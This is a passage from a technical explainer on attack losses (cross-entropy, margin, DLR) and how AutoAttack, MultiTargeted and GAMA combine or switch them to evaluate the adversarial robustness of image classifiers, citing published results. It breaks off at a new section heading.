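# Choosing, combining and searching for loss functions in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

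## What does an attack loss do, and why is no single loss reliable?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. On the way to the label it computes one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities without changing their order:

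$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. An adversarial example is an input changed within a permitted limit so that the classifier gives a wrong label. This limit is called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and it is defined using a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, where the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, meaning that each color value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

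Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. An attack can miss an adversarial example but cannot find one where none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) warn in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that a weak search may therefore create a false sense of security.

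### From a wrong label to a loss

An attacker wants the classifier to assign a wrong label. The 0-1 loss measures this directly, since it equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to try every combination, so the attacker needs to know in which direction to change them. The 0-1 loss doesn't provide a direction because its slope is zero everywhere except where the loss jumps between 0 and 1, and there the slope is undefined. Attackers therefore maximize a differentiable attack loss instead, which many papers call a surrogate loss. It rises gradually as the correct class loses its lead over the others.

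The standard way to maximize it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is a misnomer, since the method climbs. With $S$ for the set of permitted images around the original, $\eta$ for the step size and $L$ for the attack loss, one step under an $\ell_\infty$ budget reads

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(z(x^{(k)}),y\big)\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Every pixel value moves by the same amount $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection $P_S$ then clips each value that has left the permitted range. A run starts either from the original image or from a random point in $S$, and attackers often repeat it from several random points. Each step costs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

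The best fixed step size differs from model to model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size during the run, so the user sets only the number of steps. APGD starts with a very large step, $2\epsilon$, and adds a momentum term that carries part of the previous movement into the next. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 percent of the run, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss so far has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found.

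On 43 models, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants in 32 cases with the cross-entropy loss, and in somewhat more with the two other losses defined below. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84 percent under the PGD variant that was most often the best of the six, and 54.00 percent under APGD. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53 percent. On these models, changing the loss therefore lowered robust accuracy several times as much as changing the step-size rule.

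### The three standard losses

Most attacks use one of three hand-designed formulas. Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers also minimize in training:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

The margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Croce and Hein added the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin by another difference of logits:

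$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\mathrm{Margin}}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. Cross-entropy depends on all the logits, the margin on two and DLR on three. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) treats this difference as central to how the losses behave. Margin and DLR are positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, while cross-entropy has no threshold that separates right from wrong predictions.

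In this form, all three losses are untargeted, so any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack pushes toward one chosen class $t$, so the attacker maximizes $\log p_t$ instead of the cross-entropy, or $z_t - z_y$ instead of the margin. The DLR denominator must also change, to $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2$. With the original denominator, a target ranked third would make the numerator equal to minus the denominator, and the loss would stay at $-1$ with zero gradient.

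Targeted attacks are useful even when any wrong label will do, because an attacker can try many targets in turn and keep whatever succeeds. Croce and Hein compared APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, with five random restarts, to the targeted version with nine target classes. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 models for datasets other than MNIST. On most models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the untargeted version gave lower robust accuracy. Part of the targeted version's advantage may come from having nine runs instead of five.

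### A maximum in the wrong place, or out of reach

Xia, Li and Li (2021), in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, give a useful account of what can go wrong. They work with risk, which is one minus robust accuracy, and distinguish three quantities. In the formulas $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is the 0-1 loss, $f$ the classifier, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over images and $B(x,\epsilon)$ the permitted set:

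$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

$$R' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x^{*}),y)\big],\quad x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} L(f(x'),y)$$

$$R'' = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(\hat{x}),y)\big],\quad \hat{x}=\text{the output of an actual algorithm}$$

$R$ is the true risk, $R'$ is the risk one would measure with a perfect maximizer of the attack loss, and $R''$ is the risk measured with PGD or some other algorithm. Suppose that 50 of 100 images have an adversarial example within the budget, that the highest point of the loss is adversarial for 47 of them, and that PGD finds adversarial examples for 45. The measured robust accuracy is 55 percent, but the true robust accuracy is 50 percent. Three points of this five-point gap come from the loss and two from the search.

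Only $R''$ is observable on a large network, so a real experiment cannot measure the two parts separately. $R''$ can also exceed $R'$, though never $R$, because a search that stops short of a badly placed maximum may happen to stop on an adversarial example.

The gap between $R$ and $R'$ arises because attacks borrowed cross-entropy from training. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so minimizing it in training also pushes errors down. An attacker maximizes it instead, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the 0-1 loss rises. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two outputs of a classifier. With ten classes, they could be as follows. Output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Output B gives the correct class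 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the other eight 0. Only B is misclassified, yet its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 2.21 for A. An attacker who could reach both outputs and maximized cross-entropy would choose A and report that the model had withstood the attack.

With ten classes, any cross-entropy between 0.69 ($\log 2$) and 2.30 ($\log 10$) can occur with either a right or a wrong label. With two classes this range shrinks to a single value and the problem disappears, while with a thousand its upper end rises to 6.9. The example proves that the failure can occur, but not how often real images lead to such a choice.

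The margin loss does not have this defect. Robey and colleagues prove that, ignoring exact ties, its maximum over all wrong classes and all permitted changes is positive if and only if an adversarial example exists. The same holds for DLR, because its denominator is positive and so does not change the margin's sign. For these two losses $R'$ equals $R$, so any failure of the attack must come from the search.

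Even if a loss has the correct sign on every image, its size does not measure robustness. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that ranking classifiers by worst-case average loss always matches ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is the 0-1 loss, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. For example, if a two-class model has logits $(t, 0)$ and the first class is correct, the predicted label is right for every positive $t$, but the margin loss is $-t$ and so varies. Evaluations therefore use the loss to guide the attack, then measure robustness by counting how many predicted labels are still correct.

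*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a parallel empirical result for two adversarially trained models (models trained on adversarial examples). Their average cross-entropy rose almost identically over 20 PGD steps, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The parallel is loose because the loss curves were measured at a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies at a budget of 0.2.

The second kind of failure can occur even in a simple classifier. Gowal and colleagues describe one with a single input number and three classes, and the following numbers reproduce the shape of their example. The permitted change $\delta$ runs from $-1$ to 1, and class 0 is correct. Let $z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\delta$ and $z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\delta$. The margin loss is the larger of the two, which forms a V with its lowest point at $\delta = 0$. Its maximum is 0.5, at the left end, where the classifier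 makes an error. At the right end it reaches only $-0.2$, and the label is still correct. If PGD starts right of zero, it climbs to the right end and stays there, so it fails half the time with one random start and a quarter of the time with two.

A targeted attack on class 2 maximizes a linear loss, so it succeeds from any starting point. Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example for 96.16 percent of the inputs that had one, and for 92.39 percent of those where only one wrong class was reachable. Running one targeted margin attack per wrong class succeeded on every input that had an adversarial example, and they prove that this always works for linear models with a convex permitted set.

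The proof does not extend to deep networks, for which the same paper constructs cases in either direction. Empirical results are still good. Robey and colleagues ran a 30-step targeted margin attack toward each wrong class on nine CIFAR-10 models, and their results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points. AutoAttack is the fixed ensemble of four attacks usually used as the reference. Here and below, a point is one percentage point of robust accuracy.

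Both failures also occur on a real network. Xia and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and picked images on which a standard loss had failed but a loss found by computer search had succeeded. They plotted the losses over the plane between the two results. In one plot, the cross-entropy was highest in a region where the model's label was right. In another, the standard loss agreed well with the 0-1 loss, but 100 steps of PGD had not reached the region of high loss. The images were hand-picked and the plots are flat slices of a space with thousands of dimensions, so they show that both failures exist but not which is more common.

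### What happens when someone rescales the logits

Multiplying all logits by a positive number doesn't change the predicted label, so it doesn't change which inputs are adversarial examples or the true robust accuracy. For example, dividing the logits (20, 5, 3) by ten gives (2, 0.5, 0.3), and the first class, which is the correct one, still has the largest logit. But this rescaling can change the measured robust accuracy a great deal.

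| Attack loss | Value at (20, 5, 3) | Value at (2, 0.5, 0.3) | Gradient on the correct logit, before (size) | After (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.34 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.29 |
| Margin | −15 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DLR | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, which approaches zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. For logits of (20, 5, 3), its magnitude is only 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, but PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget can still take a step because it uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying the logits by ten, to (200, 50, 30), shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻⁶⁵. This is too small for the single-precision numbers in which networks usually compute, so the gradient rounds to zero and PGD stops changing the image.

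Dividing the logits by ten fixes this, but it also changes the search direction. Cross-entropy pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability. At the original scale, the runner-up gets 88 percent of that push and the third class gets 12 percent. After the division, they get 55 and 45 percent. The main advantage of a cross-entropy attack is that it can work on several wrong classes at once, but how much it does so depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect the classifier's decisions.

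With the margin loss, rescaling the logits reduces the correct class's lead from 15 to 1.5, but the gradient on the logits keeps its size. Only an extreme rescaling could still do harm. The drawback is that the margin loss uses only two logits, those of the correct class and the runner-up. When the runner-up changes, the gradient jumps, and *MMA Training* (2018) reports unstable gradients for this reason, though in training and not in attacks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) points out that one of the two logits can also have a much larger gradient than the other. The search then follows that term alone and may end at a poor solution.

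DLR stays at −0.88. The tenfold rise in the last columns cancels the division by ten, so the gradient on the image is unchanged. DLR was designed to be unaffected by scale, but it can put little gradient on the correct logit. At (20, 5, 3) the gradient is −0.007 on the correct logit, +0.059 on the runner-up and −0.052 on the third class, so it mostly separates the two wrong classes from each other. If those two classes had equal logits, the gradient on the correct logit would be zero.

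The rescaling problem is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein found an instance in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model's accuracy on unchanged images was 81.30 percent. It fell only to 79.67 percent under APGD with cross-entropy, but to 44.50 percent under APGD with untargeted DLR. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made ordinary PGD far more effective.

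Such masking can arise unintentionally. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that training can correct an error by enlarging the last layer's weights without changing their direction, which also enlarges the logits. Masking can also have causes other than scale. A defense by Xiao and colleagues makes the classifier's output discontinuous, and choosing among the three losses would not have revealed how far its accuracy could fall. APGD left accuracy at 39.99 percent with cross-entropy and 32.34 percent with targeted DLR, whereas a random search that uses no gradients lowered it to 20.44 percent.

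### Which loss wins, and on which images

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD with each loss on 25 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. They used 100 steps of fixed size and started from the original image, so the attack had no randomness. The margin loss gave the lowest robust accuracy on 22 models and cross-entropy on two, and they tied on one. Compared with the margin loss, cross-entropy left robust accuracy 6.3 points higher on one CIFAR-10 model and 1.2 points lower on another. DLR never gave the lowest robust accuracy, but its result was usually less than a point above the margin loss's.

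The order of those two losses reverses on Croce and Hein's larger collection, which includes many defenses that depart from plain adversarial training. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model there, and never more than 5 points better. The ranking seems to depend on the model attacked, with the margin loss slightly better on ordinary robust models and DLR safer where masking is possible. Antoniou and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the best loss for a given model in advance.

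The best loss for a model overall is not the best for every image. Croce and Hein observe that attacks with similar robust accuracy may succeed on different images. In their test of a randomized defense by Yang and colleagues, the model still classified 30.1 percent of 1,000 images correctly after APGD with cross-entropy and 31.9 percent after APGD with DLR. Using the better of the two attacks for each image reduced this to 26.3 percent. Because the defense is random, some of the difference may be due to chance, although the reported standard deviation is only 0.85 points. Taken at face value, the figures mean that about 38 images withstood cross-entropy but not DLR, and about 56 withstood DLR but not cross-entropy.

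## How does AutoAttack combine several losses?

Keeping the better of two attacks for each image, as Croce and Hein did with Yang and colleagues' defense, is a small attack ensemble. In general, the evaluator runs several attacks independently on every image, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $i$ correctly after attack $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images and $m$ attacks, robust accuracy under the ensemble is

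$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j=1}^{m} r_{ij}$$

Adding another attack multiplies each product by 0 or 1, so it can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. If the classifier is deterministic, every success the new attack adds is genuine.

Take ten images that a classifier labels correctly before any attack. A cross marks an image that the attack breaks.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
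|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| DLR | | | | × | × | × | × | | | | 60% |
| Both | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 30% |

DLR is the weaker loss here, but adding it lowers robust accuracy by 20 points because it breaks images 6 and 7, which the other loss misses. A third attack that broke images 1 to 6 would be the strongest of the three on its own, but it would not lower the ensemble's robust accuracy any further. An attack that broke only image 8 would leave robust accuracy at 90 percent on its own, but adding it would lower the ensemble's robust accuracy to 20 percent.

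### One loss for each wrong class

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues is an ensemble whose members differ only in the wrong class they target. Each run starts from a new random point and maximizes $z_t - z_y$ for one wrong class $t$, and the next run targets the next class. With ten classes and 180 runs, each of the nine wrong classes gets 20 runs. If there are too many classes to target them all, the user can restrict the attack to the few wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

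An evaluator could instead use the same 180 runs for random restarts of an untargeted attack, but a restart changes only the starting point, not the loss. If a share $p$ of starting points leads to an adversarial example, $n$ restarts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The one-dimensional example in the previous section had $p = 0.5$. Gowal and colleagues also illustrate a harder case in which two restarts succeed only 25 percent of the time, which makes $p$ about 0.13. Nine restarts would then succeed 73 percent of the time, whereas two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. On their random linear classifiers, restarts also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach. This is a problem for evaluation because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

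On real networks, MultiTargeted's advantage was smaller but consistent for CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks 180 runs of 1,000 steps, tuned the untargeted attack separately for each model and left MultiTargeted at fixed settings. Robust accuracy on an adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues was 44.51 percent under the untargeted attack with restarts and 44.05 percent under MultiTargeted. On a model by Zhang and colleagues, the figures were 53.70 and 53.07 percent. More restarts hardly helped the untargeted attack, and one targeted run per class did better than hundreds of untargeted restarts.

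The choice of attack also changed how two ImageNet models from Xie and colleagues compared. The version with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than the standard one under the untargeted attack, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

MNIST was an exception. With 1,800 runs each, restarts left a model by Madry and colleagues with 88.21 percent accuracy, and MultiTargeted left it with 88.43 percent. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the model's outputs. They compared the logit gradients at a hundred random points around each of several test images and found that the gradients varied much more on this model than on the CIFAR-10 models. Each targeted loss then has many local maxima, and dividing the runs among nine classes leaves fewer starting points for each loss. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller, more nearly linear MNIST model, which fits the explanation,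 although the comparison covers only a few networks.

### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. Only two of them use gradient ascent on a standard loss, so the ensemble varies the search method as well as the loss.

AutoAttack first runs untargeted APGD with cross-entropy once, for 100 steps. Croce and Hein kept this loss untargeted because that form is widely used and gave the best results on randomized defenses.

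AutoAttack next runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which gives each wrong class its own loss. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each toward one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the image counts as broken if that change fits within the budget. At each step FAB treats the logits as linear functions of the image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance to the point where class $t$ draws level with the correct class is then

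$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t) \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. For example, a lead of 2 and a gradient sum of 50 give a distance of 0.04, slightly more than the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. FAB moves toward this estimated boundary, with a pull back toward the original image, and then calculates the distance again. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the lead and the gradient by ten, so the rescaling that disables cross-entropy has no effect on $d_t$. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which costs too much with a thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB toward nine target classes, again with 100 steps each.

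Square Attack comes last and uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, computes the new logits and keeps the change if its loss improves. The squares shrink during the run, which ends after 5,000 queries, each a forward pass.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Each attack starts from the original image or a random point near it, so AutoAttack is an ensemble rather than a chained attack. On a deterministic model, the order of the attacks therefore affects the computing time but not the result, apart from differences due to random draws.

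These settings are for the standard version. The project documentation, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, also describes a version called "plus" that needs more computation. It adds untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and untargeted FAB, and runs each untargeted gradient attack with five restarts. A third version, "rand", is for classifiers with a random element. It runs untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and untargeted APGD with DLR, and each step follows the average of 20 gradients computed at the same point, because a single gradient may be mostly noise.

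Randomness also weakens the ensemble rule. Buntender points out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack evaluates the model only once to decide whether an attack has succeeded. An input that fools the model one time in three may happen to fool it on that evaluation. AutoAttack then drops the image, so no later attack can search for an input that fools the model nearly every time. The modified software evaluates each input 20 times and keeps the one that the model classifies correctly least often. This raised the success rate by up to 10 points on defenses that use a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise, to clean the image before classifying it.

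### The 2020 experiment

Croce and Hein ran the standard version of AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness and six for $\ell_2$, and compared the robust accuracy with the figures the models' own authors had published. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy on 48 models. On the other model, its figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. The median drop was 3.9 points, but the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, so a difference of about a point may be due to the choice of images.

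The four attacks disagreed more on some defenses than on others. In the table below, the two models by Madry and colleagues use plain adversarial training. The other three come from papers that proposed a different training loss (Pang and colleagues), a constraint on the network's gradients (Chan and colleagues), and the discontinuous outputs described in the previous section (Xiao and colleagues). Entries are percentages of images still classified correctly, on CIFAR-10 unless the row names another dataset.

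| Defense | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

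Targeted APGD was most often the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On its own, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one on 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Those 17 included all nine MNIST models, on which Square Attack was the strongest of the four.

Every attack except targeted APGD failed badly on at least one model. Cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48 percent on Pang and colleagues' model, where two other attacks reduced it to zero. FAB didn't fool Xiao and colleagues' model on any image. Square Attack left accuracy at 88.55 percent on an earlier model by Pang and colleagues, while targeted APGD reduced it to 0.01 percent. Croce and Hein give Square Attack's worst shortfall as 70 points, but that figure appears to exclude this earlier model, which is listed in their appendix. Targeted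 APGD did worst on Xiao and colleagues' model, where it finished 12 points behind Square Attack.

On these 49 models, AutoAttack was useful mainly because evaluators did not have to know beforehand which attack would work. Pooling the successes of attacks that break different images mattered less. The full ensemble's robust accuracy was never more than 2.2 points below that of the best single attack, and the difference was 0.24 points on Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. An evaluator who relied on one attack and chose badly could have overestimated robust accuracy by almost 90 points.

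For the randomized defenses, Croce and Hein used the averaged gradients described above and, where computationally feasible, a version of Square Attack that averages over 20 forward passes. Six of their nine results are for three versions of one defense by Grathwohl and colleagues, each tested at two budgets. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. The cross-entropy attack was the strongest single attack every time. It keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has changed, so the input is more likely to stay misclassified when the model's random element changes. FAB stops at or very near the boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label. On Grathwohl and colleagues' models, FAB left accuracy between 63 and 83 percent, compared with 7 to 49 percent for cross-entropy.

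### Is the whole ensemble necessary?

Most of AutoAttack's computation goes to images that it never breaks. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues removed AutoAttack's parts one at a time and tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. The following figures are for an adversarially trained WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget.

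| Attacks run | Success rate | Queries per image, on average |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 |
| + FAB, targeted | 32.2% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 |

Square Attack accounts for 3,393 of these queries, close to the average of 3,400 per image that results from using 5,000 on each of the 68 percent of images that the earlier attacks had failed on. AutoAttack therefore needs more queries when a model is more robust. Stopping after the two APGD attacks would have avoided 78 percent of the queries without changing the result. On all three adversarially trained models that Melis and colleagues tested, under both norms, FAB and Square Attack each added at most 0.1 points. Random starting points and averaged gradients also made almost no difference. Shorter runs may be enough on such models too, since the 30-step targeted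 attack by Robey and colleagues nearly matched AutoAttack.

On the fourth model, however, which used the defense of Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6 to 86.5 percent, breaking 45 percent of the images that the gradient attacks had failed to break. FAB again added nothing. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models, and the full ensemble when an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

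The case for dropping FAB is fairly strong even on the more varied models of 2020. If Croce and Hein had left it out, measured robust accuracy could have risen by at most 4.3 points on any of the 49 models, because one of the other three attacks always came at least that close to the full ensemble's result. But the same calculation gives at most 2.5 points for targeted APGD, the strongest of the four attacks. Either attack could be dropped because the other remained. On Pang and colleagues' model, dropping both would have raised measured robust accuracy from zero to as much as 36 percent. A small effect from removing one attack is therefore weak evidence that several can be removed.

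Running the full ensemble only on suspicion also poses a practical difficulty, because researchers may not suspect their own new defense. A safeguard that needs less computation would be to run Square Attack on a sample of the surviving images. If it breaks 45 percent of them, as it did on Melis and colleagues' fourth model, a sample of 50 is enough to expose the problem.

Some evaluators already combine attacks more selectively. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a defense whose output can jump after a tiny change to the image, and tests it in two steps. Wang first runs a gradient attack such as APGD against two substitute models with smoother behavior and tries the resulting images on the real model, then runs Square Attack directly on the real model. Neither step uses FAB. Square Attack is usually weaker than gradient attacks, but Wang keeps it because it can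 expose images that seem robust only because the gradients are unreliable.

AutoAttack can be too weak for unusual defenses. At its standard settings, it left Xiao and colleagues' model with 18.50 percent robust accuracy on the whole test set. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the same model, robust accuracy was 8.0 percent on 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

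## Can one attack change its loss while it runs?

AutoAttack starts each of its attacks at or near the original image, so a failed attack leaves nothing for the next one to build on. An attacker can also use several losses within a single run of PGD. The simplest way is to maximize a weighted sum

$$L^{(k)} = L_1 + \lambda_k L_2$$

where $k$ counts the steps. The weight $\lambda_k$ can stay fixed or change during the run. Alternation instead uses one loss for a block of steps and then switches to another, continuing from the image reached so far. An attacker can also adapt the loss to each image, by rescaling its logits or by choosing which wrong class to target.

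### When two gradients disagree

Suppose an image has three pixel values, and two losses, A and B, have gradients (−1, −2, 3) and (4, 2, 1). Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD moves each value up or down by the step size $\eta$. The table shows how much each loss then changes, in units of $\eta$, if the gradients stay constant over the step.

| Loss maximized | Gradient | Step | Change in A | Change in B |
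|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −2, 3) | (−, −, +) | +6 | −5 |
| B | (4, 2, 1) | (+, +, +) | 0 | +7 |
| A + B | (3, 0, 4) | (+, 0, +) | +2 | +5 |
| A + 10B | (39, 18, 13) | (+, +, +) | 0 | +7 |

The two losses push only the third pixel value in the same direction. In the plain sum, the second value doesn't move because −2 and 2 cancel, and the first moves in B's direction because B's gradient there is four times as large. Multiplying B by ten doesn't change where B has its maximum, but it makes the step for the sum the same as the step for B alone. Equal weights therefore don't give two losses equal influence. The right weight depends on the sizes of their gradients, which vary between models, images and steps.

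Alternating between the losses avoids this problem because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A step on A is (−, −, +) however large B's gradient is. But switching after every step would achieve little, since a step on A followed by a step on B returns the first two pixel values to where they started. The methods below that switch losses use each one for at least 20 steps. That is long enough to reach a different part of the permitted set, where the next loss may have a more useful gradient.

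### GAMA: an extra term that fades out

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a term to the margin loss and then remove it gradually. Their attack is called GAMA, for Guided Adversarial Margin Attack. With $p(x)$ for the class probabilities of the original image and $p(x')$ for those of the current one, it maximizes

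$$L^{(k)} = \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda_k\,\lVert p(x') - p(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The margin here is a difference of probabilities, not of logits. The extra term grows as the model's output moves away from its original value in any direction. Its weight starts at 50 and falls by 2 at each step, reaching zero after 25 of the 100 steps. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and drops by a factor of 10 at step 60 and again at step 85. The extra term has zero gradient at the original image because the output hasn't changed yet, but GAMA starts from an image with every pixel value moved by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.

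Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on the original image and (0.60, 0.21, 0.19) on the current one, and the first class is correct. The margin alone gives the probabilities weights of −1, +1 and 0, so it lowers the first and raises the second. The extra term weights each probability by $2\lambda_k$ times its change so far, which at $\lambda_k = 50$ gives −10, +1 and +9. The weights sum to −11, +2 and +9, so the attack mainly raises the probability of the third class, which has risen most so far.

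The extra term can also make the model more confident in the correct class. At $\lambda_k = 50$, this happens if the random start raises that class's probability by more than 0.01, because the term then outweighs the margin. This is one reason to let the weight decay.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested how much the decay matters by attacking a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that they had trained with the same kind of extra term in its loss. Robust accuracy was 48.40 percent without the extra term in the attack and 47.76 percent with the standard decay. A fixed weight made the attack weaker than having no extra term, leaving accuracy at 49.78 percent with a weight of 10 and 51.74 percent with a weight of 40. Decay over all 100 steps was also too slow, leaving it at 50.64 percent. The listed settings differ only in the weight and its decay, so the test isolates the change of loss fairly well. Compared with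 no extra term, the standard decay lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points here, 0.90 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and 0.06 on MNIST.

In a second test, Sriramanan and colleagues added the parts of GAMA one at a time and attacked a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and colleagues. With 100 steps and a single run, PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 55.61 percent with cross-entropy, 54.19 percent with the margin of logits and 53.94 percent with the margin of probabilities. Adding the extra term lowered accuracy to 53.73 percent, and the complete attack lowered it to 53.29 percent. The last drop of 0.44 points is hard to attribute, because Sriramanan and colleagues credit both the gradual decay and the random start.

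On ten CIFAR-10 models, one of them from the GAMA paper itself, a single run of GAMA gave a robust accuracy 0.31 to 1.04 points below the lowest from PGD, FAB, and APGD with cross-entropy or DLR. Each attack had 100 steps, but FAB took about six times as long as GAMA. When GAMA and the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues each targeted the five most likely wrong classes, GAMA's advantage shrank to between 0.14 and 0.35 points. Targeting several classes therefore seems to give some of the same benefit as GAMA's extra term. Neither helps much when gradients are unreliable. On an MNIST model trained by a fast single-step method, robust accuracy was 87.27 percent under GAMA and 79.02 percent under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

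### Margin Decomposition: one part of the loss at a time

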